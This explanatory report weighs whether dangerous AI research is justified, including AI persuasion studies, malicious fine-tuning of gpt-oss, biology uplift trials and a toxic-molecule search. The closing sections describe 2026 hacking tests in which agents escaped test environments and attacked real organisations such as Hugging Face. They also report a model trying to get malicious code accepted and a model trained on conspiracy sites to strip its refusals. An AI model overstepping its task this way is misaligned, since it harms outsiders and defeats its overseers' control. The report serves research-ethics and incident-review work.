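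*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, which compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with human persuaders who had a financial reason to try hard. Of the 1,242 people recruited, 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and either worked alone or chatted with a human persuader or Claude. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

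| How often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. This is partly because the human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time when arguing for the right answer, which left less room for improvement. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not.

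The risk to participants was low because Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and anyone who fell for a wrong answer lost only part of a small reward. Their stated purpose, that policymakers need this research to make informed decisions about AI, is a weaker justification because the same is true of almost any study. Their results suggest a more specific purpose. If people trust a chatbot less after seeing it make mistakes, a follow-up could test whether showing users its past errors protects them, and a developer could use the result.

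The stakes are higher when a study concerns personal decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people that tested whether AI could exploit cognitive biases and emotional weaknesses to steer them towards harmful choices about purchases and personal conflicts. A reviewer of this kind of study should ask whether the conflicts are real or invented, because someone who gets bad advice about their own marriage may act on it.

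*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can beat skilled persuaders. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts lost even though they could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and were offered cash bonuses of £1,000. AI also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

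The experts then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to human reply speed and message length. This result is the most useful one for defenders because it suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how quickly it supplies information. A company could slow down or shorten its chatbot's replies when people discuss politics. Users might dislike this, and it would not affect a model that a propagandist runs privately, but it is a testable safeguard.

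Google DeepMind's studies of harmful manipulation are the most directly tied to a decision, because the company uses them to assess models before release. However, the company also judges the results itself. The studies test models with and without an instruction to manipulate, which separates two problems that need different remedies. The company can rely partly on usage rules and monitoring if a model manipulates people only when instructed to, but it has to change a model that does so without instruction.

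### What happens outside the laboratory

A laboratory effect justifies much less concern if it disappears in ordinary life. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that AI is probably somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. This estimate is lower than the experiments alone suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside the lab. Linch also notes that the fundraising experiment involved donations of fractions of a pound, so it may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

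Tadepalli (2026) is more categorical in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if these models persuaded people as well in practice as in the studies, the effects should be visible, since any campaign or intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli sees no evidence of such effects.

The argument is good but not conclusive, because successful covert persuasion is hard to detect. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to write quickly in many languages. It also describes a model in AISI's own testing that went beyond its instructions while working on a cybersecurity challenge and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These examples show that people and models attempt AI persuasion, but not how many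 people it persuades.

Laboratory results could also understate how persuasive models are. Linch notes that ethical rules restrict what researchers can have a model do, while a real manipulator can let it lie freely, as the Zurich bots did. A review board that rightly forbids such lies also prevents researchers from measuring the worst case.

Most of these experiments also don't show whether a model persuaded people or manipulated them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. A ten-point shift on an opinion scale could come from either, so researchers who record only the shift cannot tell a regulator whether the model did anything wrong.

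The size of the shift may matter less than how fast and widely people can spread AI-generated content and how well they can coordinate it, which the University of Bath's policy article *Can AI persuade us?* suggests may be the main danger. That strengthens the case for studying real propaganda accounts, including how many people they reach and how long people talk to them, instead of running another experiment on single conversations.

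### Training models to win arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiment that deliberately increased persuasiveness. *Science* published it on December 4, 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. It had 76,977 participants and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

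The team tried two kinds of training. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations and produced no significant gain. For the second, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose the models' replies. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, went from shifting opinions by about six points to about nine.

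Other supposed sources of persuasive power mattered less. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The amount of information a model supplied did matter. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But models that supplied more claims also made more errors. When the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence in its arguments, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

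The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the team instructed a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Still, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which between six and seven were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

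#### How well the justification holds

AISI says such evidence is essential for designing safeguards and standards but does not specify any. The results are still relevant to at least three decisions. Lawmakers who identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training will miss a small model that someone has made persuasive. Regulators may have good privacy reasons to restrict political microtargeting, but they should not expect the restrictions to reduce AI persuasion much. Companies that test persuasiveness should check accuracy at the same time, since a change that improves one can damage the other.

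A safer study could have supported most of these conclusions. The team could have learned about prompts, model size, accuracy and simple personalisation from existing models, without training any of them to persuade. Training was necessary to show that someone with modest resources could upgrade a small open model. This finding is the best reason for the riskier part of the work, because no company can monitor such a model, but it is also the finding most useful to propagandists.

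The volunteers bore some risk too. The models made 466,769 checkable claims, about 19% of which were mostly inaccurate, so participants read about 89,000 false or doubtful claims. Everyone received a debriefing, but some of the change in opinion lasted at least a month, so a debriefing does not return people to their original views. The political risk was smaller than it might appear from these figures, because the issues were balanced between left and right and the models argued for both sides.

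### What researchers warn about and what they publish

Two smaller projects also trained models to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, with another language model as its audience.

The method draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender decides in advance what to reveal in each situation, and a rational receiver who knows this rule updates their beliefs. For example, suppose buyers think that 30% of a dealer's cars are sound, and will buy a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. A dealer who reveals everything sells 30% of the cars. A dealer who recommends all the sound cars and three in seven of the unsound ones recommends 60% of the stock. Half of the recommended cars are sound, so buyers take them all, and the dealer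 sells twice as many cars without lying about the rule.

The beliefs that the messages produce, weighted by how often each message occurs, must average to the receiver's original belief. In the example, buyers put the chance at 50% for the 60% of cars with a recommendation and at zero for the rest, which averages 30%. The sender chooses the set of beliefs that brings the highest payoff under this constraint.

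Cheng and You rewarded their model for moving a listener, also a model, towards an assigned position. After training, it moved the listener by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale over three rounds, up from 0.21. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 achieved 1.27 points without such training. The trained model also did better against two listeners it had not practised on. But how far the listener moved depended heavily on which model was listening, and the experiment did not show whether the trained model would persuade people.

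In their ethics statement, Cheng and You acknowledge the dual-use risk and write that their framework focuses on "truthful, welfare-improving persuasion". Their theory does not guarantee that persuasion improves welfare. The car buyers gain nothing on average, and half the cars they buy are unsound. The training does not ensure truthfulness either, because the reward depends on how much the listener's view changes, not on whether the position is correct.

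The statement also says the experiments involved no human subjects, although the paper reports a "human study" in which 45 people assessed 149 conversations. Some review boards might treat them as annotators rather than subjects, since they judged the models' behaviour and nobody tried to persuade them. The paper should still have explained this distinction.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues tested a small trained model on people. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone else had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused an instruction to be more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on persuasive arguments from a dataset Anthropic had published, and finally on pairs of better and worse arguments.

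The 835 participants each read texts on ten political issues. Those who read texts from the conspiracy-trained model changed their position by 0.103 on average, and those who read texts from the model further trained in persuasion changed theirs by 0.178. This is a difference of d = 0.30, about a third of the typical spread between individuals. The final stage of training had no measurable further effect, and GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text.

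These results partly contradict those of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which training by imitation did not help but selecting among replies did. Among other differences, one experiment used conversations and the other used fixed texts. Neither method is yet a dependable way to increase persuasion in general, which limits what both attackers and regulators can learn from the papers.

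The conspiracy training is the hardest part of the study to justify. Dalmiere and colleagues call it a "necessary prerequisite" because the model would otherwise refuse. But they needed only a compliant model, and GPT-4 accepted a persuasive prompt in the same experiment. A reviewer would have asked whether harmless instructions, or the persuasive arguments alone, could have overcome the refusals.

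No review board examined the study because, according to Dalmiere and colleagues, it involved only questionnaires "without any intervention on human participants". That description is hard to accept, because they randomly assigned people to read political texts designed to change their minds, and personalised those texts using details such as age, ethnicity and political views. Participants did give consent and receive a debriefing.

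| | Warning about misuse | Ethics review | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | People with little computing power could train persuasive models and avoid companies' safeguards | Approval from bodies at Oxford, MIT and AISI | Code and replication materials |
| Cheng and You | Persuasive technology has dual-use risks and needs safeguards and regulation | A statement that there were no human subjects | Base model, training method and main settings |
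| Dalmiere and colleagues | Others could use such models for manipulation or disinformation | None | Base model, detailed training settings and replication data |

All three teams warn about misuse, but none explains alongside the warning why it was still safe to publish the method. These warnings concern persuasive AI in general, so the teams could have written them without making any decision about their own work. Dalmiere and colleagues even describe their training as a lightweight approach that people could use for "persuasive communication, awareness campaigns, or education". A useful ethics statement would explain what the release adds to a propagandist's existing capabilities and what the team decided to withhold.

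### Which decisions has the research changed?

By December 2026, AISI's influence team had spent two years on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. A year earlier, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) had put the number of participants at nearly 100,000 in a talk on measuring influence. AISI says the studies were meant to find out how effective AI influence might be, why it works and how it might develop. Those are reasonable scientific aims, but the research is justified as safety work only if someone will also act on the answers.

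It is hard to trace any major decision to this work. OpenAI had already dropped persuasion from its main framework when the large study appeared as a preprint in July 2025. The EU's code of practice came out the same month, too soon for the study to have had much influence. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold followed in September, and the research may have encouraged it, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

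Influence on policy can be slow and informal, and officials may have used AISI's results without saying so. But with a programme of this size, AISI should be able to name a safeguard, a rule or a release that the research changed.

Some recent results meet the criteria better because they bear more closely on a practical choice. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) draws on AISI's summary to describe an experiment with 14,779 UK adults. A conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. Organisations that run petitions could use this result to decide whether to label or limit signatures that follow a conversation with a chatbot.

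Gausen also reports that people who used AI companions over time came to want more time with them but enjoyed it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment. Developers choose how warm and attentive to make a chatbot, so they can change how they train it in response to these findings. A company that wants customers to become attached could use the same findings to choose its settings.

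### The dispute over whether to do it

Supporters of this research argue that regulators can't regulate a risk until someone has measured it. This argument is convincing where a rule depends on a threshold, since a company that promises safeguards for very persuasive models needs a way to recognise one. It is less convincing for conduct that is wrong at any level of skill. The EU banned certain deceptive and manipulative uses of AI without first establishing how much a chatbot could change people's opinions.

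They also argue that persuasion can correct false beliefs. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. In the quiz experiment, Claude improved people's accuracy when it argued for the right answers.

Some studies cite this benefit to justify broader research than it supports. A team that wants to correct false beliefs can train a model to argue for true claims and penalise it for errors. Rewarding a model for moving people towards any assigned position instead develops a general tool, in the hope that the right people use it. Because persuasiveness trades off against accuracy, the most persuasive version of a model may also be a poor choice for public education.

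The main objection to such papers is that they explain how to make messages more persuasive, which political campaigns, advertisers and fundraisers all want to do. Most of what these groups would do with a published technique is legal, so they could adopt it openly, and it could spread quickly through ordinary business.

But the same demand means that academic research may add little, because campaigns and advertisers already test their own messages and can measure votes, sales and donations directly. They would probably have discovered that facts and evidence work well. This argument is strong for a simple prompt but weaker for a method that depends on tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after. Few small propaganda groups could afford to collect that data, and a team that publishes it saves everyone else the expense.

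The added risk therefore seems small for simulations, archived discussions, pooled results, tests of released models on informed volunteers, and most findings about what fails to persuade. The finding that personalisation adds less than a point might save a propagandist some money, but it gives campaigns one less reason to collect personal data.

The risk is larger when a team publishes something that others can run or reuse, such as the weights of a persuasive model, a scoring model or the data needed to build one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scoring model through OpenAI's service, so they had no weights to release. Someone who trained an open model on the same conversations could release its weights, and that release could not be undone. Reviewers should consider the code, the data and the weights separately, because a team may need to publish its statistical analysis but not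 the conversations someone could use to train a similar model.

Newer models could raise the risk further. In 2025 the scoring method added little to commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results understate what the method can do, and point out that choosing among replies to different prompts would probably work better. A team testing this on a current open model would be trying to produce a more persuasive system than the published one. It would need a specific defence to test and a secure place to keep the model, and it could not cite the 2025 results as evidence that the risk was small.

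## The criteria applied to studies that make a model more dangerous on purpose

A persuasion experiment that goes wrong usually does limited damage. Research on hacking and on biological or chemical weapons carries higher stakes, and researchers have to decide how closely their experiments should resemble real attacks or weapons. OpenAI trained a model to be as dangerous as possible. A research group in Massachusetts gave novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones. A drug-discovery company used its own software to design nerve agents on a computer.

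### Malicious fine-tuning and the release of gpt-oss

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, and that an attacker can train the refusals away. So they measured how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss and compared the result with models that people could already use.

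| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the company's High threshold | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Similar or slightly better on most tests, clearly better on one | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

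OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either area. The company released gpt-oss in August. CFG notes that OpenAI had delayed the release in July for more safety tests, so the decision does not seem to have been made in advance.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison was cautious in that respect. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

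The 2025 hacking result was bound to become outdated quickly. Extra training hardly helped the model because it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so a developer cannot cite the result to support releasing one.

#### What the outside reviewers could and could not do

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI fully carried out five of the urgent ones. For example, it corrected a test of laboratory procedures that had overstated models' scores, and it added training material closer to that test. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counts eight.

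The remaining urgent recommendation was to define clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know which decision depended on the study but not which result would have changed it. They cannot rule out that the company would have released the model after a somewhat worse score.

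The reviewers improved the test but had no power to refuse anything. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between drafts of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

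#### Was there a safer design?

Testing only the ordinary version of gpt-oss would have been safer, but it would not have shown how dangerous the model could be made. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. A team could make those two changes, skip the specialised biology training, and still learn much of what OpenAI learned.

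OpenAI could not have known this before it ran the experiment. Later developers can start with the milder version and go further only if the model nears a threshold. They should not assume that specialised training will always add little, since a different model or better data could change the result.

### Which developers have repeated the test

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the milder version before releasing its open model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how staff trained variants of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking. The variants gave no more help than existing open models, which contributed to the decision to release Inkling. The company credits OpenAI with the framework but describes no further training in biology or hacking, so it tested a less capable attacker than OpenAI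 did.

Meta left out malicious fine-tuning when it assessed an open model for writing code. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak because one expert can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. CFG reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without guardrails have already appeared. Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and intends to explore it. Meta also observed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

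Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves a similar gap. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the cut and 33% for its predecessor. These scores measure the effect of the cut, but not how easily an attacker could recover the lost 9.5 points.

Outside researchers have also adopted the approach. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who fine-tune specialised biology models. When such a model's weights are already public, a bad result cannot stop the release, so an outside team has to justify its study by another decision the result could inform, such as whether the next developer should rely on filtering its training data.

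Malicious fine-tuning is thus spreading but has not become standard. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues recommended in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers treat worst-case tests of this kind as a necessary step before any open release. The team came from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so the proposal does not come only from opponents of open weights.

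Both Tse and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in danger can add up if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best one already available. Ten releases that each add three points will raise the level by 30 points without anyone refusing a release. Meta's assessment shows how this can happen. OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly because it added little, and nine months later Meta used it as one of the baselines for judging that its own model added little. An absolute limit that no release may cross, whatever else is available, would prevent this.

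### Uplift trials with harmless tasks

Wallace and colleagues relied on test questions, whereas an uplift trial directly measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers give people a practical task, let a randomly chosen half use AI models, and compare the two groups' results. Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, researchers choose a task that requires similar skills but produces something harmless.

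*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices do biology. Earlier trials had mostly been small pilots or brief. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous conversations. The other group had only the internet. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence.

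| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and the experts had greatly overestimated both groups' performance. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials lists. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a manual technique that is hard to explain in text.

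The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

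A computer-based trial gave a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models outperformed those without on seven of eight sets of biology questions and digital tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that some of these tests mainly measured the model's ability.

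#### What a stand-in protects and what it loses

The laboratory trial involved a modified virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. It is not known to cause disease, so an accident or theft would have done little harm. Participants did learn techniques with dangerous uses, but most were undergraduates who could have learned them in an ordinary laboratory course, so the added risk was small.

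The stand-in made the trial less realistic. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so they could not test whether a model helps someone obtain equipment or set up in secret. They also simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine them into one project. These choices made the work easier than a real attempt, but participants could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

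#### Does an uplift trial change a decision?

The trial was published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and AI companies had released newer models by then. A company that has to decide on a release within weeks cannot wait for a trial like this. The results did not determine whether any particular model would be released, and Hong and colleagues describe their purpose broadly as grounding policy discussions in evidence.

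A more specific decision would be how far to trust cheaper tests. Companies and regulators rely heavily on benchmark questions, but the contrast between the two trials suggests that high scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. This also answers the objection that the researchers should have run only the safer computer trial, which would have been misleading on its own. However, a laboratory trial remains useful only if researchers repeat it with stronger models often enough to show whether the gap is closing.

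The trial's review went further than an American IRB requires. An IRB approved the treatment of participants, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on that board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main outcome in advance, which limited any influence on the results. A board without funders would still have been a better judge of whether to publish.

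### The search for toxic molecules

The best-known demonstration of this kind predates ChatGPT. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at its 2021 conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reproduces part of the resulting paper, in which the team admits it had never considered such misuse before.

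In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a company's software that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

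The danger of the new molecules is uncertain. Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* points out that the software could have been wrong and that the molecules might all be non-toxic. The software also generated known weapons, which suggests that it was searching in the right area, but an attacker would still have to make a molecule and find out whether it worked. Less reliable predictions also make the study less valuable as a warning.

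#### Can alarm justify a study?

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper, which a King's academic co-wrote, as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. That was a reasonable aim at the time, since even a team with decades of experience in the field had overlooked the danger. The Spiez conferences also provided a suitable audience, because they examine how new technology could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

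No particular decision depended on whether the search succeeded. The team could also have shown more safely that software built to avoid a property can be used to seek it, either by describing the idea in its talk or by demonstrating it with a harmless property such as bitterness. But neither approach would have generated VX, the result that made the work famous, so much of the study's influence came from its most dangerous part.

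Ekins, the company's chief executive, reports that White House officials were in contact later the same month, that the FBI telephoned, and that the team spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Ekins adds that companies and government bodies proposed collaborations. Ekins's recommendations range from ethics training to restricted access to software, and most rely on voluntary action.

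The study seems to have led to no binding rule. Even in biology, the ban in the US policy of July 2026 covers almost no purely computational design. Attention can be an early step towards policy, but after more than four years the study's defenders should be able to name something that changed. Ekins also has doubts about the publication, asking "should it have even happened?" Repeating the demonstration today would be even harder to justify, because a team could no longer claim to be alerting anyone to the risk.

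### How the three studies compare

| | OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Laboratory uplift trial | Search for toxic molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that depended on it | Whether to release the model | No single decision, but it can show how far to trust cheaper tests | None |
| Safer alternative | Remove refusals and add a browser, without specialised training | A trial on computers, which gave a different answer | A description, or a search for a harmless property |
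| What it left behind | A more dangerous model, which OpenAI did not release | Records of novices questioning unfiltered models | A list of candidate poisons |

OpenAI's study has the strongest link to a decision, but it also produced the most convenient tool for an attacker. A thief could use the fine-tuned weights immediately but would need a chemist and a laboratory to use the list of molecules. OpenAI's team therefore had the greatest need for a plan to secure and delete its model. The uplift trial needed the least protection, although an attacker could learn from its chat records which questions get useful answers.

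The studies also differed in when outsiders reviewed them. METR read a draft that reported preliminary results from another OpenAI model, and OpenAI used the comments when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. The advisers to the uplift trial commented on its design. In the Urbina study, the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and referees then removed details beyond those the team had already cut. These reviews limited what readers learned, but the 40,000 molecules were already on the company's server. A reviewer who had seen the plan first could have suggested the harmless version, or at least required the team to count the molecules and delete the list.

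## Running a dangerous test without harming outsiders

A study with a sound safety justification can still harm people while it is running. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AISI disclosed that AI agents in hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real organisations or people who had not agreed to take part.

### The tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how well it can hack, so testers give it a simulated network and ask it to retrieve a protected piece of data. They usually switch off the safeguards the released model would have so they can see everything it can do.

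In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model. OpenAI describes this as routine testing in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later identified other outsiders whose exposed login details the agents had used. Hugging Face reported the attack first, without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

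Anthropic's and Google's models reached outsiders during tests that Irregular, a security company, had built for AI developers. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers gave the fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access by mistake, so a few agents targeted the real site.

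Such cases can be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

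Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google told reporters that the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, also lists a case in which a Meta model compromised another organisation's systems.

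AISI's test was meant to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on an alert human.

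| Who disclosed it | When it happened | Who was affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face and other outsiders | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | One incident in January 2026, the others by late July | Three organisations in the first disclosure, then a fourth incident | July 30 and September 9 |
| Google | May 2026 | Three companies | September 18, after a report in The Wall Street Journal |
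| AISI | July 25–28, 2026 | A software maintainer, GitHub users and others | August 4 |

Incidents were far more frequent at AISI than at Irregular. They occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine in 43 for Mythos 5 alone. Irregular puts its rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates are not directly comparable, partly because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. A mistake in some of its task instructions also led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

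Even a rate as low as Irregular's leaves a substantial risk of an incident, because the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. At one incident per 10,000 simulations, a batch of 5,000 has a 39% chance of producing at least one. Staff may also miss it, because the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a simulation, in logs already full of attacks that the agents were supposed to carry out.

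### How AISI stopped and restarted

AISI's response is the most fully documented, and another institution could use it as a procedure.

1. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.
2. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.
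3. Over the following days they checked all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, to see whether anything similar had happened elsewhere.
4. They notified GitHub, helped it remove what the agents had left behind and contacted the other people affected. On August 3 they told OpenAI.
5. On August 4 AISI published its report, along with a longer technical account. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.
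6. On October 1 it announced that it had made the changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluations.

AISI had promised three changes. The first was to restrict internet access, which had been standard in its hacking tests. Staff now have to justify access each time, and finer controls, which AISI already had in all its other evaluations, limit what an agent can reach. The second was live monitoring that can flag or block an action during the test. The third was to redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that the model can complete each task by the intended route.

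AISI counts the one-hour response from the alert, which came up to three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring that had not been built for the test. Live monitoring should shorten the delay before an alert. Limits on internet access protect outsiders more reliably, because they still work when monitoring misses something.

AISI made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes them as a first phase, and AISI restarted only "most" evaluation activity. It did so three weeks before it published its investigation of why the agents had behaved as they did. That order is defensible if the new environment contains a model however it behaves, which is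 the standard that AISI (2026) sets for itself.

Independent scrutiny was less complete. In August AISI was still working out the scope of a review by METR. AISI and Anthropic, the organisations most closely involved, conducted the two investigations published on October 23. None of the three changes gives anyone outside AISI a say before a test begins, and the August report does not specify who inside AISI judges whether a test needs the internet.

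### What to ask before a test starts

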